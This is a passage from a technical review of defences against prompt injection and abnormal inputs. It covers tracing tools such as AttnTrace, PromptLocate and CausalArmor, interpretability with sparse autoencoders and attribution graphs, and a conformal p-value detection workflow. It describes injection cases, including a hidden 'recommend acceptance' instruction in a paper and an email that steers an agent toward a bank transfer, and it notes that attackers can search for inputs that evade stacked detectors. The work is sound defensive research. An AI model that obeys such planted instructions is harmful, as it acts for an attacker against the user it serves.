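AttnTrace needs access to a model's attention weights, so for closed models the researchers used Llama as a stand-in. When GPT-5 had followed a planted instruction, AttnTrace still found 92% of the affected segments using Llama, and removing the five segments it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. In another test, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search an 18,350-word scientific paper that had received a glowing review from GPT-4o-mini. The top-ranked segment contained a hidden instruction to recommend acceptance.

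Tracing can also come before detection. DataSentinel's false positive rate on long documents fell from 100% to 6% when Wang and colleagues gave it only the three segments that AttnTrace ranked highest. It missed 0% to 21% of attacks in this setup, depending on the attack type.

PromptLocate looks for the injected text itself and doesn't use the model's answer:

1. It splits the text wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next.
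2. It finds the first segment at which a modified version of DataSentinel flags all the text so far. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector passes the rest.
3. It checks the segments after each instruction for data that belongs to the injection, such as a text that the attacker wants the model to classify. These segments make the remaining text less probable to a small language model.

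The second step examines growing stretches of text because the detector is unreliable on single segments, missing 63% of the contaminated ones. The full method had precision and recall of at least 0.95 against seven kinds of attack. Jia and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the located text matched the injected text. PromptLocate scored 0.94 to 0.98, while six attribution-based methods scored 0.21 to 0.78. Attribution is less useful when the injection spoils the answer but the model doesn't carry out the injected task.

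On AgentDojo, PromptLocate's recall ranged from 0.73 for Slack to 0.96 for banking. Removing the located text still cut the attack success rate on Slack from 92% to 5%, so the missed parts were mostly harmless. The search took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics card and 6 on an H100. PromptLocate can't find a false document that contains no instruction, because its second step would have nothing to detect. AttnTrace can find such a document if it affected the answer.

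### Tracing an agent's actions

CausalArmor tests whether an agent's action came from the user's request or from something the agent read. It computes a leave-one-out score for the request and for each tool output, which is how much removing that input lowers the action's log-probability, divided by the number of tokens in the action. It flags any tool output that scores higher than the request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their emails and the agent proposes a bank transfer, an action ten tokens long. Removing the request hardly changes the transfer's log-probability, but removing one email lowers it by 20. The scores are about 0 for the request and 2 for the email, so CausalArmor flags the email.

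CausalArmor then has another model remove the instruction from the email, deletes the agent's reasoning since that point, and lets the agent choose again. A smaller model calculates the scores, because providers of closed models often don't reveal log-probabilities. On the simulated shop assistant, CausalArmor cut the attacker's success rate from 89% to 4%. The agent completed 71% of normal tasks, down from 74%, and normal tasks took 38% longer.

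Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in this reasoning in *Influence Is Not Authority*. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number with a tool. The number strongly affects the transfer, but the user authorised the payment. The researchers built 24 cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. This made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, according to their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's score. On average, the score changed more than when they replaced Alice with an unauthorised recipient.

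No single threshold worked, because one that avoided all false alarms in these cases missed most of the unauthorised actions. The cases are few and artificial, but the same pattern appeared in 29 decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks. The request had more influence than the tools in 75% of the relevant cases where the user had supplied the value, and in 17% of those where the agent had to look it up.

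Other systems also evaluate the traced text. *AgentWatcher* (2026) traces an action to a short part of the context, then uses a second model to check whether that part contains an injected instruction. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but also reduced the task completion rate from 60% to 28%. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's intent supports each tool call or outside content is driving it. In the matched cases, it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

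The text alone may not show whether an action is legitimate. For example, forwarding a document to a colleague is routine, but it may be theft if the recipient is unknown. *DriftNet* (2026), a method for finding injections in records of an agent's steps, therefore also uses the user's contact list.

### Features inside the model

Segment scores show which text mattered but not what the model did with it. For that, researchers often rewrite the activations as sums of learned features. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector *h* as

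$$\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a direction from a large dictionary, $z_j$ is the strength of that feature and *b* is a constant vector. Most of the strengths are zero, so a person can inspect the few active features and often find a meaning for each, such as nationalities. A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the input of one of the model's processing blocks and predicts the block's output, so its features describe a step of the computation.

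Both learn their dictionaries from a sample of text. If the model uses other directions on a new kind of text, the dictionary describes its activations badly. The *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* paper, from May 2026, measures this mismatch with what it calls the faithfulness gap. It takes the *r* directions in which the activations for the new text have the most energy, and the *r* main directions of the dictionary. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ are the matrices that project a vector onto these two sets of directions, the gap is

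$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when the two sets span the same space.

The paper proves that the gap limits how much activation energy the dictionary's directions lose compared with the best possible *r* directions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the energies of the new activations along their main directions. Then

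$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{extra loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

Suppose there are two dimensions with energies of 9 and 1, *r* is 1, and the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees from the best direction. Then $\Delta^2 = 2 \sin^2 30° = 0.5$, and both bounds equal 2. The best direction loses 1 unit of energy and the dictionary's direction loses 3, a difference of 2.

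The repair first rotates the dictionary into the space that the new activations occupy, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It then adjusts the dictionary's directions to reconstruct the new activations more accurately. Both steps leave the feature strengths unchanged. The repair needs about 2,000 unlabeled activation vectors from the new text and took under three seconds on the two main models.

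In one example, GPT-2 had to complete a prompt with the word "American". The researchers measured how much more the three top features contributed to 20 nationality words, the correct class, than to ten unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary, meaning the features contributed less to the nationality words, and +1.39 after the repair. The repair changed only the features' directions in the dictionary, not which features were active or how strongly.

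The bound concerns lost energy, which is only a stand-in for faithfulness. The paper also measured normalised comprehensiveness, the drop in the output when the top features are removed, for a GPT-2 transcoder on unfamiliar prompts:

| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjusted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and adjusted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

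Closing the gap completely made comprehensiveness much worse, so a small gap doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The best result came from balancing alignment with accurate reconstruction.

Most of the evidence comes from small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. On Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The prompts the paper calls adversarial come from HaluEval, a collection designed to make models state falsehoods, so the results don't show how the repair would work on planted instructions. The operator also has to notice a new kind of text before adapting the dictionary to it.

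### Error nodes as a warning

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 with its circuit-tracing method, show how much of a model's computation on a single prompt the transcoder features fail to explain. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens, and the edges show how strongly one node affects another. Libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) now help other researchers build these graphs.

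To build a graph, the program replaces processing blocks of the model with transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the program then adds an error term to each transcoder's output, equal to the block's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. If a block outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1), the error is (0.5, 0). With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on the prompt used to compute the errors. The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which have an effect but no known meaning.

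Error nodes account for whatever the features miss, so the graph reproduces the output even when the features explain little. Exact agreement is therefore not evidence of a good explanation, just as attributions that sum to the correct total are not evidence of one for integrated gradients. The share of influence that comes from error nodes is more informative. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two ways to measure it. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence between the input and the output that never passes through an error node.

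The paper's own transcoder scored best of the four compared, with 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 10% of the influence at each step comes from errors, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence along a five-step path is free of them. Even with this transcoder, over a third of the influence passes through errors that nobody can interpret.

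An analyst could calculate these scores for normal prompts and treat a new prompt's graph as incomplete if its scores are much lower. The published figures are averages for comparing transcoders, so they don't provide a threshold for single prompts. A high score doesn't rule out tampering, because a planted instruction in plain English may activate only familiar features.

The graph also leaves out some of the computation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one passage and not another. This matters for injections because some detectors look for attention heads whose attention shifts from the user's request to the planted instruction.

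*ADAG* (2026) avoids transcoder errors by tracing the computation through the model's own neurons. Its graphs omit neurons whose attribution falls below a threshold, so the analyst would have to measure how much influence those neurons had.

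## How do detection and attribution fit into one workflow?

A combined workflow checks each input before computing its attribution map, then tests the map and shows the reader both results together. When abnormal inputs are rare, most of a single detector's flags are false alarms, so a second detector should examine the flagged inputs before anyone acts on them. How to handle an input that both detectors flag depends on who will read the map.

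### The order of steps

The procedure below uses two detectors and one attribution method. The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.02 apply to p-values, which put the scores of different detectors on the same scale.

```
explain(x, reader):
    if the file check or the preprocessing check fails:
        report the fault and stop

    status = "passed"
    p1 = p_value(first_detector, x)
    if p1 <= 0.05:
        p2 = p_value(second_detector, x)
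        if p2 <= 0.02:  status = "flagged"
        else:           status = "cleared by second detector"

    route = choose_route(status, reader)
    if the route includes a map:
        map = attribution(classifier, x, reference_input)
        if the map changes unusually under noise
           or with another reference input:
            add "unstable map" to status and choose the route again

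    show the reader what the route allows, with the status
    log the input, p-values, status, map and settings

every month:
    review a sample of the log and update the calibration scores
```

The file check looks for changes made between the camera and the model. The camera's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and the workflow computes it again when the file arrives at the model. If the two hashes differ, someone has altered the file or a fault has damaged it. A match does not rule out tampering, because an attacker may have edited the photograph before the first hash or put a sticker on the object.

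A preprocessing fault can make every input abnormal. If a classifier was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 but now receives values between 0 and 255, even a routine photograph is far from the training data. A developer can catch this by running a few stored images through the program and comparing the outputs with the known ones. The detectors, the classifier and the attribution method should also receive the same preprocessed image, because an attacker can construct a large photograph that becomes a different picture when shrunk. A detector that examines only the large version would miss the change.

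The first detector has to be fast because every input goes through it. The second can be slower, and it should rely on different evidence. A developer might start with a Mahalanobis distance and follow it with PASA, which measures how logits and attributions change under noise. For hidden triggers, Keenan and colleagues suggested functional attribution as the slow confirmation step. At the speeds in their tests, running STRIP on every image and functional attribution on 5% of them would take an average of 0.009 seconds per image.

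### Setting the thresholds

A raw abnormality score means little by itself, because a squared distance of 17 may be extreme for one network and ordinary for another. A conformal p-value compares the score with those of *n* normal inputs that the developer has set aside, called the calibration set:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a(X_i) \ge a(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Here $a$ is the abnormality score and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the calibration inputs. If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, *p* is (1 + 4)/1000, or 0.005.

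If the new input is also normal and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if the score is among the 50 highest, which happens 5% of the time. This holds however the detector works, so a developer can apply the formula to any of the scores in the workflow, including the test of the map.

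The calibration inputs must not come from the detector's training data. A nearest-neighbour detector stores its training examples, so each has a distance of zero to itself and looks too familiar. New normal inputs would seem unusual by comparison, and the detector would flag too many of them.

The guarantee covers false alarms on data like the calibration set, but not missed attacks. A detector that returned random numbers would still have valid p-values, and at a threshold of 0.05 it would flag 5% of both normal and tampered inputs. Only tests on abnormal inputs can show how many of them a detector catches, and the results hold only for the kinds tested.

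Even the false positive rate is guaranteed only on average across calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a company works with one calibration set, and an unlucky one can make its detector flag too many inputs for as long as the company uses it. If scores are continuous, the true false positive rate of the rule *p* ≤ α follows a beta distribution with parameters *l* and *n* + 1 − *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For α = 0.05, one calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 9% with *n* = 99 calibration inputs, and above 6.2% with *n* = 999.

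A stricter threshold can protect against an unlucky draw of calibration inputs. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for the threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below α with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, an operator who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5% would flag inputs with p-values up to 0.039 instead of 0.05. The stricter threshold will miss some abnormal inputs that the looser one would have caught.

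### Most flags are false alarms

The chance that an input with a p-value of 0.005 is normal depends partly on how common abnormal inputs are, so it isn't simply 0.5%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs have been tampered with, and the workflow uses two independent detectors. The first catches 90% of tampered inputs and flags 5% of normal ones. The second catches 95% of tampered inputs and flags 2% of normal ones.

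| | Tampered | Normal | Share tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both | 85.5 | 99.9 | 46% |

The first detector flags 5,085 inputs, all but 90 of which are normal. The second narrows these to about 185, of which nearly half are tampered. If a person needs five minutes to review each flagged input, the second detector reduces review time from 424 hours to about 15. But the workflow misses about 15 tampered inputs, 10 at the first detector and 4 or 5 at the second. Later steps can't recover the first 10, because only flagged inputs go on to the second detector.

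A false alarm about tampering may still be useful. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 radiology feasibility study, most of the scans that monitoring flagged had real quality problems, such as wrong positioning or a medical device in the image, and staff can repeat such scans. Ordinary faults are probably much more common than attacks, so an operator should estimate the base rate of each separately.

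An operator who processes inputs in batches can also limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags the *k* inputs with the lowest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged inputs are then normal. The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but p-values from one calibration set are dependent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit of α still holds on average over calibration sets.

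The procedure needs more calibration inputs when attacks are rare. To flag 100 of 100,000 inputs with α = 0.1, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0001. With 999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the operator needs at least 9,999 to reach 0.0001.

Other procedures fail when p-values are related. Fisher's test, for example, multiplies the p-values of a batch to judge whether it contains any abnormal input. According to Bates and colleagues, when the batch and the calibration set are both large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

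### When detectors make the same mistakes

The 46% figure is correct only if the two detectors' errors are independent. Detectors often use the same activations, and both may flag a normal image because it is blurred or contains a ruler. Suppose the second detector still flags 2% of all normal inputs, but 20% of those the first flagged. Both detectors then flag about 999 normal inputs instead of 100, and the share of tampered inputs among those flagged by both falls from 46% to 8%.

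Two detectors can make related errors even if they share no components, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and both detectors always catch them. The other half are hard, and each detector independently catches 50% of these. Each detector then misses 25% of attacks overall, and 12.5% get past both, twice the 6.25% that multiplying the overall miss rates would give. An attacker who knows about both detectors can increase this overlap by searching for changes that evade both.

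To measure how the two detectors' errors are related, a developer can run both on the same normal inputs and count how many both flag. If the first flags 500 of 10,000 and the second flags 200, independent detectors would both flag about 10. A count of 100 would mean the second detector flags 20% of the inputs it receives from the first. The developer should repeat the count for each kind of abnormal input, since two detectors may have unrelated errors on one attack and identical errors on another. Published error rates for each detector alone can't replace this measurement.

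Calibration can solve the problem for normal inputs. The developer sets the second detector's threshold using only normal inputs that the first detector flagged, drawn from data not used to set the first threshold. The second detector then flags 2% of the normal inputs that reach it, however closely the two detectors are related. Collecting 999 such inputs takes about 20,000 normal images, because the first detector flags only one in twenty. If the detectors make similar mistakes, the new threshold will be stricter, so the second detector will raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

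Detectors can also run side by side, which suits the first stage because Lorenz and colleagues found that few detectors do well on both attacks and natural shifts. If the workflow sends an input to the next stage when either of two p-values is at most 0.025, the false positive rate can't exceed 5% on average, however the detectors are related. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a more general way to combine several scores through conformal p-values, with a proven limit on false alarms for the calibration set in use.

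In this arrangement, more attacks get through when the detectors tend to miss the same ones. If two detectors miss 10% and 5% of attacks independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the first detector also misses every attack that the second misses, 5% get past both, and the first adds nothing.

### Where to send a flagged input

When a detector flags an input, the operator can withhold the attribution map, show it with a warning, explain the flag instead of the prediction, or send the case to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) advises fitting the explanation to the needs of different stakeholders, the task and the system's level of autonomy. A driverless car, for example, needs a safe automatic response because nobody has time to read an attribution map.

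For a user such as a patient or loan applicant, withholding the map is usually best. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* withholds the prediction along with a poor explanation, so the user isn't left with an unexplained decision. But about half of the flagged inputs in the example above are normal, and an applicant shouldn't lose a loan just because their form is unusual, so a person should take over flagged cases.

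An auditor needs the attribution map along with a warning, the p-values and the settings. The map should not be withheld, because a company could then keep embarrassing decisions out of an audit by classifying those cases as abnormal. The auditor should also compare how often the detectors flag different groups of people. If one group made up only a small part of the calibration set, the overall false positive rate could be 5% while that group's was much higher.

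An investigator wants to know what is wrong with the input, so the explanation of why it was flagged should come first. The attribution map for the prediction then shows whether the classifier relied on the suspicious part.

Inputs that pass also need a label, and "no abnormality found" is more accurate than "verified". In the example, 10 of the 94,915 inputs that pass the first detector are tampered, or about one in 9,500. This risk is low partly because only one in 1,000 inputs was tampered before any check.

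### Testing the map

Some attacks change the attribution map without changing the prediction, so an input can pass both detectors and still have a misleading map. The workflow therefore repeats the attribution on slightly noisy copies of the input and measures how much the pixel ranking changes. Noise also changes the maps of normal photographs, so the workflow computes a p-value by comparing this change with the changes measured on normal inputs.

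Changing the reference input tests whether the attributions depend on that choice. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which most features' integrated gradients scores changed sign when the reference was switched from all zeros to the average input. Both maps can be correct, but a reader who sees only one may assume it is the only one possible. If a conclusion such as "the classifier relied on the background" holds for only one of two sensible references, the report should include both maps.

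Comparing two attribution methods is a weaker test. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement is therefore normal, and it is weak evidence about a particular input unless both methods explain the same output relative to the same reference.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and its output, the definition of a feature, the reference input, the number of steps, the results of tests, and colour scaling and other display changes. In one of their examples, integrated gradients explains the logit of an image classifier with a blurred reference and 200 steps, and the error is below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. The checklist has no item on whether anyone checked the input for abnormality. A report from the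 combined workflow should add the detectors' names and p-values, and the date of the calibration set.

### Logging and recalibration

Conformal p-values are valid only while normal inputs keep resembling the calibration set. After a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the first detector might flag 15% of ordinary scans instead of 5%. A sustained rise in the share of flagged inputs suggests that normal inputs have changed, though it could also mean an attack. The radiology study used CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It raised few alarms, which matters because staff start to ignore alarms when they receive too many.

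Recalibrating on recent inputs can bring attacks into the calibration set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this usually makes p-values too high, so the detector misses more outliers. Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration inputs are attacks with very high scores, and only four normal ones score at least as high as a new input. The attacks raise the new input's p-value from 0.005 to (1 + 4 + 10)/1000, or 0.015, so a detector with a threshold of 0.01 would no longer flag it. If the attacks score lower than normal inputs, as PGD images did with the energy score, p-values become too low and false alarms increase.

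Removing every flagged input before recalibrating causes a different problem, because the detector flags more normal inputs each round. The first round removes the 5% of normal inputs with the highest scores. The new threshold flags those and 5% of the rest, or 9.75% of all normal inputs, and another round raises this to 14.3%. A person can prevent this by reviewing a random sample of all inputs and removing only the abnormal ones, whether or not the detector flagged them.

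A random sample won't show how many attacks the workflow misses. In the example, a random 1% of the inputs that passed the first detector would contain 949 inputs, of which an average of 0.1 would be tampered. It is more practical to insert known abnormal inputs regularly and count how many get through. The operator must keep these inputs from affecting real decisions and should keep them out of the calibration set.

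### One photograph from start to finish

A clinic uses a classifier to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, and a doctor uploads a photograph of a mole with purple ink strokes beside it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. **File and preprocessing.** The hash matches the camera's, and the program shrinks the photograph to the size that the classifier expects. The ink was on the skin before the camera took the picture, so this step can't detect it.
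2. **First detector.** The Mahalanobis score is high, but 31 of the 999 calibration photographs score at least as high. The p-value is 0.032, which is below 0.05, so the photograph goes to the second detector.
3. **Second detector.** This one compares small patches with patches from normal photographs. Eight calibration photographs score at least as high, so the p-value is 0.009 and the status becomes "flagged".
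4. **Routing.** The reader is a dermatologist, who gets the map with a warning and an explanation of the flag. A patient using the same classifier at home would only get a request to remove any marks and take another photograph, or to see a doctor.
5. **Attribution.** The classifier's answer is "malignant", with a logit of 3.1. A blurred copy of the photograph, the reference input, has a logit of 0.6. The integrated-gradients scores add up to 2.49, close to the difference of 2.5, so the number of steps was sufficient.
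6. **Tests of the map.** The map changes less under noise than the maps of 400 calibration photographs, so it counts as stable. The ink receives 60% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. With the average training photograph as the reference, its share is 35%. Blurring removes thin strokes but hardly changes a large mole, which explains why the first reference gives the ink more credit.
7. **Report.** The dermatologist sees the prediction and both maps, with the message "Unusual input: marks beside the lesion. The classifier's answer may depend on them." A second heat map, of the patch detector's score, highlights the strokes.
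8. **Log.** The dermatologist wipes off the ink and takes another photograph, which passes the first detector and which the classifier labels benign. The log records ink as the confirmed cause, and the developer tests the classifier on more photographs with ink.

The second photograph in the last step is better evidence than either map that the ink influenced the prediction, though lighting and angle may also have changed. Anthony and colleagues found that detectors often miss ink whose colour differs from the lesion's, so the workflow might not have reached that step. If the first p-value had been 0.08, the dermatologist would have seen one map and the label "no abnormality found". The ink would still have stood out on the map, but a busy reader might have trusted the label.

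### Available software

Open libraries provide most of the parts, but developers have to write the code that connects them. For attribution, Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes a library for PyTorch models. It includes integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and several SHAP methods, some of which accept a set of reference inputs. Its integrated-gradients function can return the difference between the sum of the attribution scores and the change in the model's output. The library also includes SmoothGrad, sensitivity and infidelity measures for testing attribution maps, and adversarial attacks for testing the workflow. Version 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum* page. The developers have retired Captum Insights, an add-on to the library.

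PyTorch-OOD supplies detectors for the same framework. Its documentation lists many scores, including Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and gradient-based ones. The project's *A Library for Out-of-Distribution Detection with PyTorch* explains that higher scores always mean more abnormal inputs, even where a detector's original paper used the opposite sign. If a score were reversed, p-values computed from it would flag the most typical inputs. The latest version listed on pepy.tech's *pytorch-ood* page is 0.4.0, from 5 October 2026, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

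Seldon publishes separate libraries for detection and attribution. Its *alibi detect* page describes detectors for outliers, adversarial examples and drift, a gradual change in the incoming data. The drift tests suit the recalibration step, and some of the outlier detectors score each pixel, which helps explain why they flagged an input. Version 0.13.0 dates from 11 December 2025. Seldon's *Releases* page records a change from the Apache licence to the Business Source License 1.1, so companies should check the terms before using the library in a product.

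Alibi Explain 0.9.6 offers SHAP, counterfactuals, anchors (rules under which a prediction stays the same) and trust scores, which estimate how reliable a single prediction is. Its developer, Seldon, lists integrated gradients only for TensorFlow and Keras models, so a PyTorch developer would probably choose Captum. Seldon refers readers who want to detect outliers or adversarial inputs to Alibi Detect.

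### Do people heed the warnings?

*Warnings and Endorsements* provides the best evidence that warnings help. In its three experiments, people adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. They should have made larger corrections on outliers, where the AI is less reliable, but participants who saw both normal cases and outliers treated the two too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only one kind of case.

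In the second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced this distance by 35% on average. An "endorsement", a notice that a case was normal, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. If the second group started at the same disadvantage as the first, they would still have been 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as people who saw only one kind of case. The third experiment found that the notices also helped with values just outside the training range. These results support labelling inputs that pass as well as those that don't. But the notices were based on comparing known feature values with the training range, so they were more dependable than an image detector whose flags are wrong half the time, and people may learn to ignore such flags.

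Explanations can make users less cautious about relying on a prediction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two language models in place of human judges and measured how often they correctly decided whether to rely on a prediction. The table shows their accuracy with and without a written explanation.

| Judge | Normal, no explanation | Normal, with explanation | OOD, no explanation | OOD, with explanation |
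|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 97% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| Both | 95% | 98% | 30% | 15% |

On OOD inputs, the explanations halved the judges' accuracy, while their average confidence rose slightly. Most of the effect comes from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o almost never recognised that an OOD prediction was unreliable. The explanations were text rather than attribution maps, and people might react differently than these models. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested people on both familiar and OOD cases. Participants found interactive explanations useful, but the explanations may have reinforced their biases.

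There seems to be no published test of the full chain, from a real detector's flag through a tested map to a person's decision. The missing experiment would recruit the people who would use the system, such as dermatologists, and assign them at random to one of five displays:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a map
- the prediction with a map and the detector's status
- the prediction with an explanation of the flag instead of a map
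- the same as the third display for inputs that pass, with the prediction and map withheld for flagged ones

The cases would include normal photographs, unfamiliar objects, adversarial examples and images altered to change only the attribution map. The researchers would fix the detectors, thresholds and routes before a separate team designed attacks against the whole workflow. The warnings must come from the detectors, including any mistakes they make, because perfect warnings would make the system look more useful than it is.

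At the base rate of one in 1,000, a participant who judged 200 cases would probably see no abnormal ones. The researchers could instead include 20 abnormal cases and choose the 180 normal ones so that warnings are correct as often as in practice. If the detectors flag 17 of the 20 abnormal cases, 20 false alarms among the normal cases would keep the share of correct warnings at 46%. Participants would still see far more abnormal cases than in real work, so a smaller follow-up should test whether they stay alert when warnings are rare.

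The study would mainly measure how often participants accept wrong predictions and reject correct ones, and secondarily how long they take per case. Comparing the second display with the third on abnormal inputs would show whether the status prevents errors that participants make with the map alone. The same comparison on falsely flagged normal inputs would measure the harm from false alarms. If the map doesn't help participants beyond the prediction and status, an operator could compute it only for auditors and investigators.
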